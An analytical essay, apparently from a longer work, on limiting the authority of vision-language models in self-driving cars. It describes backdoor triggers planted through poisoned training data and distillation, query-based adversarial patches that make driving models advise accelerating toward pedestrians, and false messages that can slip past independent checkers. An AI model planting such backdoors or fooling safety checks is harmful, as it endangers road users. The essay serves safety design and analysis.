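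Li and colleagues suggest using disagreement between their fast and slow networks as a warning sign. This could reveal when the slow network's information is out of date. But because the same encoder processes the current image for both networks, a pattern that fools it might lead both to make the same error.

Even with separate encoders, both components depend on the cameras. Lidar or radar could detect a stopped van that the VLM misses, and Waymo notes that radar also works through heavy rain, fog and dust. But neither sensor can reveal that the VLM has misreported a light's color or that a "road closed" board is fake, since lidar would correctly detect a board in either case, real or fake.

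A separate sensor also helps less if its data goes straight into a shared network. Waymo's fast encoder has lidar and radar data that the VLM lacks, but a network that combines sensors may learn to favor the camera when their readings conflict. A stronger safeguard is a simple rule outside the network, such as braking when the lidar measures a solid object in the car's path. This requires an extra sensor and more computing, and it causes some needless braking for things like steam or a drifting plastic bag.

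### Models that judge their own proposals

Consulting the VLM only in difficult scenes, as DualDriveVLA does, limits what a manipulated VLM can do only if another component selects those scenes. If the VLM selects them itself, an attacker who manipulates it can make it intervene whenever the attack requires, or keep it from intervening at a genuine road closure.

A separate gate that decides when to consult the slow model can also improve the driving. *ASSCG* (2026) identifies periods in which consulting the model makes driving worse. In one example on a straight road, a planner crashed when it consulted its language model constantly, but not when a gate limited consultations to frames 0, 22 and 89. With fewer consultations, the planner relies on older guidance. At ten frames a second, the last two consultations would be 6.7 seconds apart, or 94 meters at 14 meters per second.

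A VLM can weaken a check more directly by scoring its own proposals. Suppose the car follows any trajectory that the model rates above 0.9. A manipulated model can rate any trajectory 1, so the threshold rejects only proposals that the model itself rates poorly. Hu and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a scoring component chooses among candidate trajectories using the driving model's own internal representation. If that representation leaves out a pedestrian, the scorer has no information that would lower the score of a path through the pedestrian.

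The same problem arises when the VLM supplies evidence to a rule-based check. In the earlier formula, the set of acceptable trajectories, $V(s)$, depended only on the situation. If it also depends on evidence $e$ from the model, the model's authority becomes

$$A(s) = \{b(s)\} \cup \bigcup_{e \in E} V(s, e)$$

where $E$ is the set of all the evidence that the model could supply and $b(s)$ is the fallback. A trajectory is available to the model if any possible report would make the check accept it. A false report of a green light, for example, makes crossing the stop line acceptable.

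Engineers can prevent this by using the model's evidence only as a further reason to reject. Then $V(s, e)$ always lies inside the set that the check would accept without the model. However, the check can no longer use the VLM's evidence to allow an exception, such as crossing a solid line to follow a police officer's signal.

Waymo describes its validation layer as "separate", "AI-based" and independent. Two neural networks can be independent in most of the ways that matter, but "separate" could mean only that the layer is a different program, which could still repeat the planner's mistakes.

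To be truly independent, the layer would need its own evidence about the road, at least for obstacles and traffic lights. Its training data and starting parameters couldn't come from the driving model, and it would have to keep working if that model crashed or overloaded its computer. Waymo hasn't published enough to settle any of these points. The validation signals from Waymo's trajectory-generating component would be a weakness if they could clear a trajectory that the layer would otherwise block, but not if they could only add reasons to reject one.

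A test could measure the layer's independence from the driving model without revealing the design. Engineers would collect dangerous trajectories that the driving model had proposed and equally dangerous ones from another source, then count how many of each the layer accepts. If it accepted 2% of the outside trajectories but 20% of the driving model's, the two systems would share blind spots.

The main drawback of keeping the checker independent of the driver is having to build and maintain a second large system. Waymo argues that fewer, larger models work better than many interconnected specialized ones, which it found unmaintainable at scale. Sharing a part between the driver and its checker saves work, but a fault in that part can then cause errors in both.

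### Labels, teachers and critics

A VLM that never runs in the car sends no messages, so it has no authority as defined here. But it may have shaped $F$, the function that determines how the car moves in each situation. If so, its influence is always present, and no expiry time or message filter can remove it.

In *VLM-AD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to label 28,032 frames of recorded driving. They drew the car's actual future path on each front-camera image and asked the model what the car was doing, what it would do next and why. The model also picked actions from fixed lists, such as "stop" or "turn left". During training, the planner learned both to imitate the human driver's path and to predict GPT-4o's answers from its internal summary of the scene, but it does not use GPT-4o when driving.

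With the labels, the UniAD planner's average distance from the human path fell from 1.03 to 0.88 meters, and its collision rate fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. The labels also raised the driving score of another planner, VAD, from 30.3 to 35.3 out of 100 on long simulated routes.

Five people checked the labels for 50 randomly chosen frames and found that 90% of the speed and turn labels and 96% of the lane labels were correct. If those rates held across the dataset, about 2,800 frames would have a wrong speed label. In one published error, GPT-4o mistook a red pedestrian signal for a traffic light and concluded that the car should stay stopped.

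An audit of this size can estimate ordinary errors but would easily miss planted ones. If an attacker had altered a share $f$ of the labels, the chance that 50 random frames include none of them is

$$(1 - f)^{50}$$

For 1% of the labels, or about 280 frames, that is 61%. A larger audit, or a second model from another company, would catch more, but automatic labeling is attractive largely because it avoids that expense. The planner in VLM-AD has some protection because it still learns mainly from the human driver's path, so false labels can compete with that target but not replace it.

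Joint training can give the language model a deeper influence. *Distilling Multi-modal Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving* describes DiMA, which trains a planner and a multimodal language model together with a shared scene encoder. The planner can then drive without the language model, but it still uses the encoder that the language model helped shape.

A teacher model has more influence than a labeler because the student learns to imitate its driving. Waymo trains its onboard models this way. It also uses a Critic, an AI system that searches recorded drives for poor behavior. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the Critic finds, trains the driving model on them, and has the Critic verify the result. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic, the driving model risks being evaluated only by its own standards.

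But the same foundation model underlies both the Critic and the driving model. If it misinterpreted a police officer's gesture, the car might respond wrongly and the Critic might fail to flag the error, so the mistake would never become a training example. The Critic does have the advantage of analyzing a finished recording, so it can use what happened next. Waymo also draws on expert judgment and on feedback from riders and communities, which don't depend on the model. People could review a random sample of the drives that the Critic had passed, but they could cover only a tiny fraction of the millions of miles driven each week.

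### Backdoors in driving models

A backdoor is a response planted in a model during training that stays hidden until a trigger appears. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors triggered by everyday objects. The compromised model recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of cases when a pedestrian held a red balloon, but gave that response in only 0.3% of real-world images without the trigger. The attacker in this scenario is the company that supplies the VLM.

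Ordinary testing may not expose a backdoored model. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a trigger that combined graffiti on a wall with a prompt in a different language. On the larger of two DriveVLM versions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with no false activations, even when only 2.5% of the training data was poisoned. The model's scores on normal driving questions mostly improved, so a developer checking for a drop in performance would not detect the backdoor. However, the trigger requires both the graffiti and the prompt, so a car that always uses the same stored prompt would never activate it.

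A tampered model can also mislead a planner that someone else trained on clean data. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts the next frames of a driving video and passes its internal features to a planner. In 5% of the training clips, the attack inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames but not the next four, so the model learned to predict that such riders vanish. The planner was trained only on clean driving, yet in 86.2% of tests the rider disappeared from the predicted video and the planner drove on when it should have slowed or stopped. The world model is not a VLM, but a planner that receives a VLM's features relies on them in much the same way.

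A backdoor is more likely to pass from a teacher model to its student when the words in its trigger come up during distillation. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found that existing backdoors in language models mostly disappeared, with success rates below 6% in the students. Their triggers were rare words that hardly ever came up during distillation. With a new trigger made of several common words that seldom appear together, up to about 60% of attacks succeeded.

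*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) used a trigger of this kind to make teachers refuse requests. Some students learned from the teacher's written answers, and others from the probabilities it assigned to every possible next token. The table shows how often each student refused when the trigger was present.

| Student | Learned from answers | Learned from probabilities |
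|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Learning only from answers did little to reduce performance in this experiment. Both groups of students averaged 31.06% on a science test that other teachers had been trained to pass. A driving company could similarly train its students on the trajectories a teacher chooses, without copying the teacher's probabilities or internal features. Neither study tested a driving model, however, and a street object is a different kind of trigger from a string of words. If red balloons appear in the training footage, the teacher's chosen trajectories will include the sudden acceleration, and the student can learn it.

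A student model can learn a backdoor even from a clean teacher. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, showed this by adding manipulated images that the teacher already misclassified in the way the attacker wanted. Developers therefore have to track where both their training images and their models come from. That may mean giving up some of the free public models and cheap outside data that made a VLM affordable.

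Searching for triggers in a finished model quickly becomes impractical. Testing 1,000 objects in 100 scenes each takes 100,000 runs, and testing every pair of those objects takes about 50 million. A downstream check that learned nothing from the same teacher can block a dangerous motion even if nobody has found the trigger, but it doesn't help if the trigger causes a harmful motion that the check accepts.

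## The same false messages in each design

Which motions a check accepts depends on the design of the stack and the kind of harm. This section compares the designs using four false messages: an instruction to proceed toward a pedestrian, an instruction to stop on a freeway, a report that a police officer is waving the car through a red light, and a message that makes the car drift slowly out of its lane.

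The classical and learned planners receive the false message as a command, sometimes with features, while in the other two designs the model writes a trajectory with the same intention. The comparison assumes that the attacker has manipulated only the VLM and that the road is dry. The classical planner has hard constraints on obstacles, lanes and red lights, and the check on proposed trajectories enforces the same rules. Both use evidence that the VLM doesn't control, and the VLM can't override the rules. If the check rejects a trajectory, the car brakes to a stop in its lane. The learned planner has its own sensors but no written rules, and nothing checks its output. The end-to-end car has openpilot's caps on steering and acceleration, automatic emergency braking and a supervising driver.

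| False message | Classical planner | Learned planner | Checked trajectory | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proceed" toward a pedestrian | Obstacle constraint stops the car. It needs the pedestrian's predicted path. | Learned caution probably stops the car. It needs a clear detection of the pedestrian. | Collision check stops the car. It needs the predicted path early enough for the fallback. | Emergency braking or the driver may stop the car. Either has to notice the pedestrian in time. |
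| "Stop" on a freeway | The car stops. Only an added rule could refuse, and it would need proof that the road ahead is clear. | The car probably slows. Learned habit might resist if the planner's sensors show a clear road. | The car stops. A rule for the rear gap could soften the braking if it had the follower's distance and speed. | The cap softens the braking. The driver can override it after seeing that the road is clear. |
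| "An officer is waving us through" | Red-light constraint holds the car. It needs the light's color from another source. | Learned caution may hold the car. It needs the light's color and enough weight against the message. | Traffic-law check holds the car. It needs the light's color from another source. | Only the driver can hold the car, by seeing that there is no officer. |
| Sideways drift | The command list can't express it. With a wider interface, the lane constraint needs the lane edges. | Commands can't express it, but features might. Learned lane keeping needs the lane edges. | Lane check stops the drift. It needs the lane edges and the car's exact position. | Only the driver can stop the drift, by noticing it within about two seconds. |

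These outcomes are deductions from the assumptions, not test results.

### "Proceed" toward an occupied crosswalk

Suppose the car is traveling at 14 meters per second, or about 50 km/h. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 meters per second squared, it needs

$$14 \times 0.3 + \frac{14^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 20.5 \text{ meters}$$

to stop. An independent system therefore has to detect the pedestrian before the car is that close, about 1.5 seconds before it would reach the crosswalk. If detection comes at 15 meters, the car still reaches the pedestrian at about 8 meters per second.

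A braking rule needs more than a pedestrian's current position if the pedestrian is still walking toward the car's path. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) adds a simple braking module to an end-to-end driving model. A detector finds road users in the front camera image, and the module brakes for the nearest one within 1.3 meters of the planned path when avoiding a collision would require braking at more than 3 meters per second squared. If a pedestrian is standing in the path of a car moving at 14 meters per second, this rule would start braking about 41 meters away. But a pedestrian walking toward the middle of the path at 1.4 meters per second comes within 1.3 meters of it only 0.9 seconds before reaching it. If the car would reach that point at the same moment as the pedestrian, it is only 13 meters away when the rule can first respond.

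In one of the simulated runs, 6 of the 12 remaining at-fault collisions involved obstacles about two meters to the side that came within range too late or not at all. A wider range would detect more of these obstacles but cause more needless braking. A classical planner or a trajectory check that predicts the pedestrian's movement can begin braking sooner.

The end-to-end car depends on its emergency braking, because no cap would stop it from holding a steady speed. Nearly all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds now have some form of emergency braking, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The stricter federal rule covers pedestrians at up to 45 miles per hour, well above the speed in this example. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the regulator proposed in November 2026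 to move the rule's deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

Written logic can also catch some bad decisions. *GuardAD* (2026) tested a logic-based guard on DriveLM in a scenario where a pedestrian rushes into the lane. DriveLM failed in 65% of 20 trials on its own and 40% with the guard, while an experienced human driver failed in 35%. The test scored DriveLM and the guard on recordings, and counted a stop command as successful if it came within the 2.5 seconds before the collision. At 14 meters per second, a command in the last 1.5 seconds would come too late to avoid the collision.

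All of these protections need evidence that the attacker can't change. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated an attack on cars that share sensor data with one another. False data made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear to be out of the way. In 4 of 10 cases, the victim delayed braking until it was less than 1.5 seconds from a collision, down from 2.6 seconds.

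### "Stop" on a freeway

Now suppose the car is traveling at 30 meters per second with another car 45 meters behind at the same speed. If both brake equally hard, the gap shrinks only by the distance the follower travels before braking. A driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds travels $30 \times 1.5 = 45$ meters in that time, which uses up the whole gap. If the front car brakes at 8 meters per second squared and the follower at only 6, the follower hits it at 15 meters per second.

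Capping the front car's braking at 3.5 meters per second squared keeps the gap at about 36 meters or more if the follower brakes at 6. But the cap would also lengthen the stop at the crosswalk, so a designer could lift it only when an independent sensor detects an obstacle.

The usual obstacle rules don't forbid the false stop, because they mainly protect what is in front of the car. A rule that covers the rear gap could make the braking gentler, but the car would still stop in a freeway lane. In the checked design, even rejecting the stop can trigger a fallback that also stops the car.

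A learned planner might ignore a false message to stop on a clear freeway because human drivers rarely stop there, but one trained to follow such messages, such as Senna-2's, would probably slow down.

False evidence can cause the same harm without any command. The attack on shared sensor data also made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the victim's lane. The victim braked on 9 of 12 clear roads and lost 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second.

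Training a model to avoid collisions can also make it stop needlessly more often. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) retrained AutoVLA on its failures and tested it on recordings from a real vehicle. The share of cases without a collision rose from 55.9% to 74.0%, but the rate of unnecessary braking in matching scenes also rose, to 12.8%. Another model, LAW, had no collisions before retraining because it barely moved.

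### An officer at a red light

The claim about the officer is hard to check because the motion may be safe. If the intersection is empty, a collision check would not reject a path through it. Even when there is traffic, the check must account for cars that are still far away. A car that starts from rest and accelerates at 2 meters per second squared takes about 4.5 seconds to travel 20 meters. A car on the cross street at 14 meters per second covers 63 meters in that time, and a building may hide it at that distance.

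A strict red-light rule stops the violation if the light's color comes from a source the VLM doesn't control. But the car also stays stopped when a real officer waves it forward, and may block an emergency vehicle. To accept only genuine exceptions, a second component would have to recognize the officer, interpret the gesture and determine that it was meant for this car.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) met a similar limit in *OmniDrive* when they generated training data for a driving VLM. They wrote rules to identify trajectories that hit an object, hit the edge of the road or ran a red light. Their labeled scenes didn't contain enough information to cover all traffic law, so they had GPT-4 judge the rest from the images. If a car handled exceptions this way while driving, one VLM would be checking another, and a person in a fake police uniform might fool both.

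### A slow drift out of the lane

A car 1.9 meters wide in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane has 0.8 meters on each side. At a sideways speed of 0.4 meters per second, it reaches the line in

$$\frac{(3.5 - 1.9)/2}{0.4} = 2 \text{ seconds}$$

and would touch a car of the same width in the middle of the next lane after four. At freeway speed, this takes a change in direction of less than one degree, so caps on steering and acceleration don't prevent it. A driver who notices the drift immediately and responds in 1.5 seconds has half a second to spare, but the first part of the drift looks like ordinary wandering within the lane.

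Checking the whole trajectory is easier. Three seconds of drift would take the car 0.4 meters over the line, so the check can reject the plan while the car is still in the middle of the lane. This requires locating the lane edges and the car to within a few tens of centimeters. A simpler limit on distance from the planned route may not work. In Hiratsuka and colleagues' simulated drives, the typical car that left the road was 0.67 meters from the route, and successful drives often strayed about as far.

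A short command list protects better here than any check, because it has no command for "drift". The model could send "change lane left", but a classical planner would then wait for a gap. Features sent to a learned planner might still push the path sideways.

### How the ranking changes with the harm

The classical planner and the checked trajectory protect best against the false "proceed". On the freeway, a checked car whose fallback brakes hard may be more dangerous than an end-to-end car that brakes gently and has an alert driver. Of the four designs, the end-to-end car handles the drift worst and the command list handles it best. The strict red-light rule protects against a false officer, but it also makes the car less useful around a real one.

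Hiratsuka and colleagues' results show a similar shift within a single system. They ran the same driving model through 150 simulated scenes with and without the braking module. The table gives the average number of scenes with each outcome.

| Outcome | Without emergency braking | With emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 34 | 11 |
| Hit from behind | 15 | 24 |
| Left the road | 22.5 | 29 |
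| Left the allowed corridor around the recorded drive | 10 | 12 |

The module prevented two-thirds of the at-fault collisions but increased the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. It couldn't correct steering errors, and road departures became somewhat more common, perhaps because cars that would have crashed earlier now drove far enough to leave the road. In the first run with braking, sideways failures accounted for 64% of the lost score.

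The module was a clear success under the simulator's scoring, which doesn't count being hit from behind as the car's fault. A regulator who counted all injuries might judge it differently. The gains may also be smaller in other scenes, because the researchers tuned the braking thresholds on the same 150 scenes they used for testing. The tests don't show how well the module would handle a false sign, because they involved no attacker and the module shares a camera with the driving model.

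### Adversarial patches in simulation

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) used adversarial patches to put two dangerous messages of this kind into three driving models. These patches are printed patterns that mislead a neural network without containing a readable instruction, whereas Burbano and colleagues' CHAI attack used words on signs.

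The models produce different kinds of output. Dolphins produces conversational text. It was also trained to predict the car's speed and turning angle for the next second, but *Dolphins* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) presents it as an assistant that complements an automated driving system. Omni-L, the OmniDrive version in the study, writes text that can include trajectory coordinates. *LeapVAD* (2025) describes a system that picks one of six behavior commands and sends it to a classical planner, which penalizes getting close to obstacles. Hu and colleagues therefore list it among dual-system designs.

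Fernandez and colleagues ran two scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the first, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses. A patch of about one square meter on a bus shelter is designed to make the model recommend accelerating. In the second, the car travels at 85 km/h in the right lane of a highway, with a concrete barrier to its right. A patch two meters wide on a billboard is designed to make the model recommend a right turn.

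The attacker could query the models but had no access to their internals. Starting from random noise, the search made small changes to the patch and kept moving in the direction that brought the model's answer closer to a target sentence. It measured closeness with

$$L = 1 - \frac{e_{\text{out}} \cdot e_{\text{target}}}{\lVert e_{\text{out}} \rVert\, \lVert e_{\text{target}} \rVert}$$

where $e_{\text{out}}$ and $e_{\text{target}}$ are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the two texts. The loss $L$ is zero when the meanings match. Each patch took about 6,000 queries. The search also varied the patch's position, brightness and contrast slightly, so that the result would keep working as the car moved.

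The table shows the share of camera frames in which each model gave the unsafe advice, and the share of crosswalk frames in which its description mentioned the pedestrian.

| Model | Unsafe advice, crosswalk | Unsafe advice, highway | Unsafe advice, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 3.8% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
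| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 5.1% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 6.3% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The bad advice usually persisted. Its longest unbroken run averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, at half-second intervals, so a filter that waits for three to five frames to agree would often pass it on. LeapVAD recovered more often than the others when the car was within 7.5 meters. But at 30 km/h, a car with the same delay and braking as in the earlier crosswalk example needs 8.3 meters to stop, so much of that recovery would come too late.

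The models also gave bad advice about dangers they had correctly described. LeapVAD mentioned the barrier in 52.1% of the highway frames with a patch and advised turning right in 81.7%. These shares add up to 133.8%, so it did both in at least a third of the frames. Software that compared the advice with the description could have caught those cases, but not the many in which the patch also removed the danger from the description.

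Fernandez and colleagues call the experiments closed-loop, but they measure success by the model's advice in each frame. They report no collision counts and describe no downstream check. A planner with lidar would probably have detected both the pedestrian and the barrier. LeapVAD's own planner might have prevented some of the unsafe motions, and "turn right" isn't among the six commands it accepts. The results therefore show that an attacker can produce the false message, but not how often the car would act on it. Teymoorianfard and colleagues likewise found in their attacks on Alpamayo that errors on recorded drives can't fully capture what happens to a moving car.

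### Transfer between models

An attacker at the roadside may not know which model a car uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) therefore made a patch for each of the same three models and tested each patch on all three. They ran each combination five times in each scenario. The table shows the success rates at the crosswalk.

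| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

On the highway, patches made for another model succeeded 62% to 74% of the time. A single patch optimized against all three models succeeded 64% to 70% of the time. An attacker could evidently develop a patch on a public model and use it against a car that runs a different one, at least among these three.

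When the three models' predictions were combined, the attack still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time, partly because voting doesn't help when each model is usually wrong. With the patch made for Dolphins, a majority of the three would be wrong about 73% of the time even if their errors were independent. A second VLM is therefore a poor substitute for a sensor that the patch doesn't affect.

The study also ranks the models with a transfer rate,

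$$T_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{S_{ii}}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the success rate on model $j$ of a patch made for model $i$. For LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive, this gives $72.1 / 71.7 \approx 1.01$. The paper reports 0.85, the result of dividing by OmniDrive's 84.4 instead, and the highway figures contain the same error. Correcting it raises OmniDrive's average vulnerability to other models' patches at the crosswalk from 0.81 to 0.89, above the 0.82 for Dolphins. The paper names Dolphins as the most exposed and suggests that OmniDrive's image encoder partly isolates it, but the corrected numbers point the other way.

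### Architecture or training?

The models' rankings changed too much between the two studies to show that architecture explains why some models are more vulnerable. Both papers give that explanation, citing features such as how each model connects its image encoder to its language model. OmniDrive was the least vulnerable overall in the comparative study but the most vulnerable to its own patch in the transfer study, where its crosswalk rate rose from 71.8% to 84.4%. On the highway, LeapVAD went from the most vulnerable to the least. The two studies used the same simulated town and nearly identical attacks, so the differences between models are no larger than the differences between experiments.

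The models also differ in too many ways at once. Dolphins was trained on real driving videos with written explanations, OmniDrive on recorded city drives, and LeapVAD partly on CARLA scenes, including some from Town04, the simulated town where both attack studies took place. LeapVAD may have mentioned the pedestrian more often simply because it had trained on scenes from that town. The three systems also use different language models.

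The transfer study attributes 77% to 82% of the vulnerability to the image encoders. Fernandez and colleagues describe the encoders in Dolphins and LeapVAD as based on CLIP, and Wang and colleagues explain that OmniDrive's encoder was trained partly to imitate CLIP. This shared training history may account for some of the transfer between the models.

Experiments outside driving separate the effects of training and architecture more cleanly. *Robust CLIP* (2024) used LLaVA, a general VLM whose basic design Omni-L follows, and replaced only its CLIP encoder with a version trained on manipulated images. Attacks had always made LLaVA produce the attacker's chosen caption, but they failed every time after the replacement. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) also found that the model failed completely under attack with the original encoder but resisted strongly with encoders trained this way at large scale.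 The original encoder still performed best on clean images.

In these experiments, the way of connecting images to language stayed the same, and training determined whether the model failed completely or resisted nearly every attack. However, the attacks changed every pixel very slightly, while a printed patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount. A driving developer who adopted a resistant encoder would have to repeat the tests with patches and with readable signs, because an encoder that resists strange patterns must still be able to read signs such as "road closed".

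## How much authority a useful model needs

A VLM is useful because it can read signs, but this also exposes it to forged ones. The example supports a broader argument that a VLM is most useful in the same situations where a manipulated VLM is hardest to resist. If that is right, developers can't get the benefit without some exposure to false messages, and can only try to limit that exposure through design.

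### Why usefulness and exposure come together

Let $o$ stand for all the evidence that reaches the rest of the stack without passing through the VLM, such as laser scans, the map and the list of detected objects. The car's motion depends on $o$ and on the model message $m$, so write it as $G(o, m)$. Now take Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire ahead, with clear lanes beside it, and compare it with an identical street where the vehicle has merely broken down. If nothing else in the car can detect fire, $o$ is the same on both streets. The VLM's report of a fire is useful on the first street only if

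$$G(o, \text{"fire"}) \ne G(o, \varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ means no message. But $G(o, \text{"fire"})$ is also what the car does on the second street when a manipulated VLM sends the same word. The stack can't obey the true report and disregard the false one, because its inputs are identical in the two cases.

The argument depends on a VLM adding value only where it changes what the car does, which is nearly true by definition. A model that labels recordings or explains a stop to a passenger is useful without changing the motion, but it needs no authority for that. The driving scenes that need the model may be fairly few, since DualDriveVLA ran its VLM in only about 15% of scenes and still scored slightly higher than a planner that always used one. Even a message that agrees with the stack can change the motion. Waymo (2025) explained that when a power outage darkened San Francisco's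 traffic lights in December 2025, its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked staff for confirmation first. If a VLM had provided that confirmation, the car would not have had to wait for staff.

The argument also assumes that the rest of the stack often can't confirm the VLM's message. It is weaker here than it looks, because checking a claim is easier than discovering it. Suppose a simple smoke detector gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary scenes. It would be useless alone, because the car would keep turning around for no reason. But if the car accepted the VLM's report of a fire only when the detector agreed, the detector would block 95% of false reports, provided the attack didn't fool it too. If it caught 90% of real fires, the car would keep 90% of the benefit of the VLM's fire reports. A thermal camera could also check these reports, as could ordinary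 tracking software that detects other cars turning back.

Waymo's other example, a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision, is harder. Sensors can confirm that a person is standing in the road moving an arm, and perhaps that cross traffic has stopped, but not who the person is or what the gesture means. Nearly everything useful in the VLM's message is interpretation that the other components lack.

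How much it matters that a message is unconfirmed depends on the harm a false one would do. Let $p$ be the chance that the message is true, $B$ the harm that following a true message avoids, and $C$ the harm that following a false one causes. Following it makes sense when

$$pB > (1 - p)\,C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If driving past a real fire is nine times as bad as a needless detour, the car should turn away whenever the report has more than a 10% chance of being true. If entering an intersection wrongly is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should obey the officer only when the report has more than a 99% chance of being true.

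Developers can estimate $p$ from ordinary driving, but an attacker changes it by choosing when false messages arrive. $p$ is close to zero at an intersection where someone stands in a fake uniform, no matter how accurate the model was over the previous million miles.

### The school bus in Austin

Something very like this has already happened with a person in the VLM's place. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms on January 12. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were still boarding. Five other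 vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

Remote agents at most companies send the car information or advice rather than steering it, and the car works out the motion. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office into seven driverless-vehicle companies, every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality.

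A filter like that works when the car has its own evidence against the advice. Waymo's car sent a query about the bus's signals, presumably because it had low confidence in its own reading of them, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. It would have had just as little basis for rejecting a false answer from a VLM.

### Caution-only authority

One way to loosen the argument is to accept unconfirmed messages only when they make the car more careful. If $r$ measures the risk of a motion, caution-only authority means that for every message $m$,

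$$r(G(o, m)) \le r(G(o, \varnothing))$$

A caution-only model is enough for most responses to the burning vehicle. The car can slow down, stop well short of the fire, or turn onto another street if that is no riskier than going straight. It can't make a U-turn across traffic, although turning around is one of the responses Waymo has in mind. When an officer is directing traffic, the car can obey a raised hand at a green light but not a wave through a red one.

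The rule also assumes that stopping is the careful choice, which emergency crews disputed for much of 2026. In early March, a Waymo trying to make a U-turn near a mass shooting in Austin stopped sideways across the road with an ambulance behind it. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer scanned a code on the car, reached Waymo's staff, got in and drove it into a parking garage. The episode lasted under three minutes, and the ambulance found another route. The city's emergency medical service told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the episode did not significantly affect patient care.

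WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports on a recording of a private meeting with federal regulators, in which San Francisco's fire chief complained that Waymos were frequently blocking access to fire stations. "Their default is to freeze," the chief said. In a July letter to developers that named no companies, NHTSA (2026) wrote that driverless cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into active emergency scenes, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases, and noted that human drivers who impede emergency crews can face fines or jail. *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says* (Shepardson, 2026) cites local reports that a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the fire trucks' route to a burning apartment building.

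These accounts show that a stationary car can delay an ambulance, though none describes an attack or identifies a VLM as the cause. A manipulated model with caution-only authority could make a car stop in any of the same places.

Cars in a fleet can also block a whole district, not just a lane, when many of them stop at once. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the San Francisco outage, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

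Developers also can't solve the problem by making cars less willing to stop. The Waymo that tried to get around police cars in San Francisco made the opposite mistake, continuing when it should have stopped, and California's motor vehicle department then suspended the company's freeway service, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*. A VLM is supposed to supply the judgment needed to tell when a car should stop and when it should move, but a caution-only model can act on that judgment only by making the car more cautious.

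### Permission limited by speed or time

A developer could instead let the model permit a riskier motion, as long as the motion is slow and brief. Tesla already applies a similar speed limit to people. It told Senator Markey's office that its remote staff can take over a robotaxi and drive it at no more than 10 miles per hour.

At that speed, about 4.5 meters per second, a car with a 0.3-second delay and braking of 6 meters per second squared stops in 3 meters, which suits a slow turn away from a fire. Such a turn might have helped near Redwood City, California, where a fire disrupted traffic and a Waymo got stuck among stopped cars. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* includes this incident among at least six cases in which emergency crews had to move the company's cars. In a call quoted in The Verge's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters*,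 a Waymo employee told the dispatcher that the highway patrol had turned everyone else around, but "our car is not able to turn around". The available accounts don't explain why. If freeway traffic is still flowing, though, a car turning that slowly is itself a danger, so the permission would have to depend on independent evidence that traffic has stopped.

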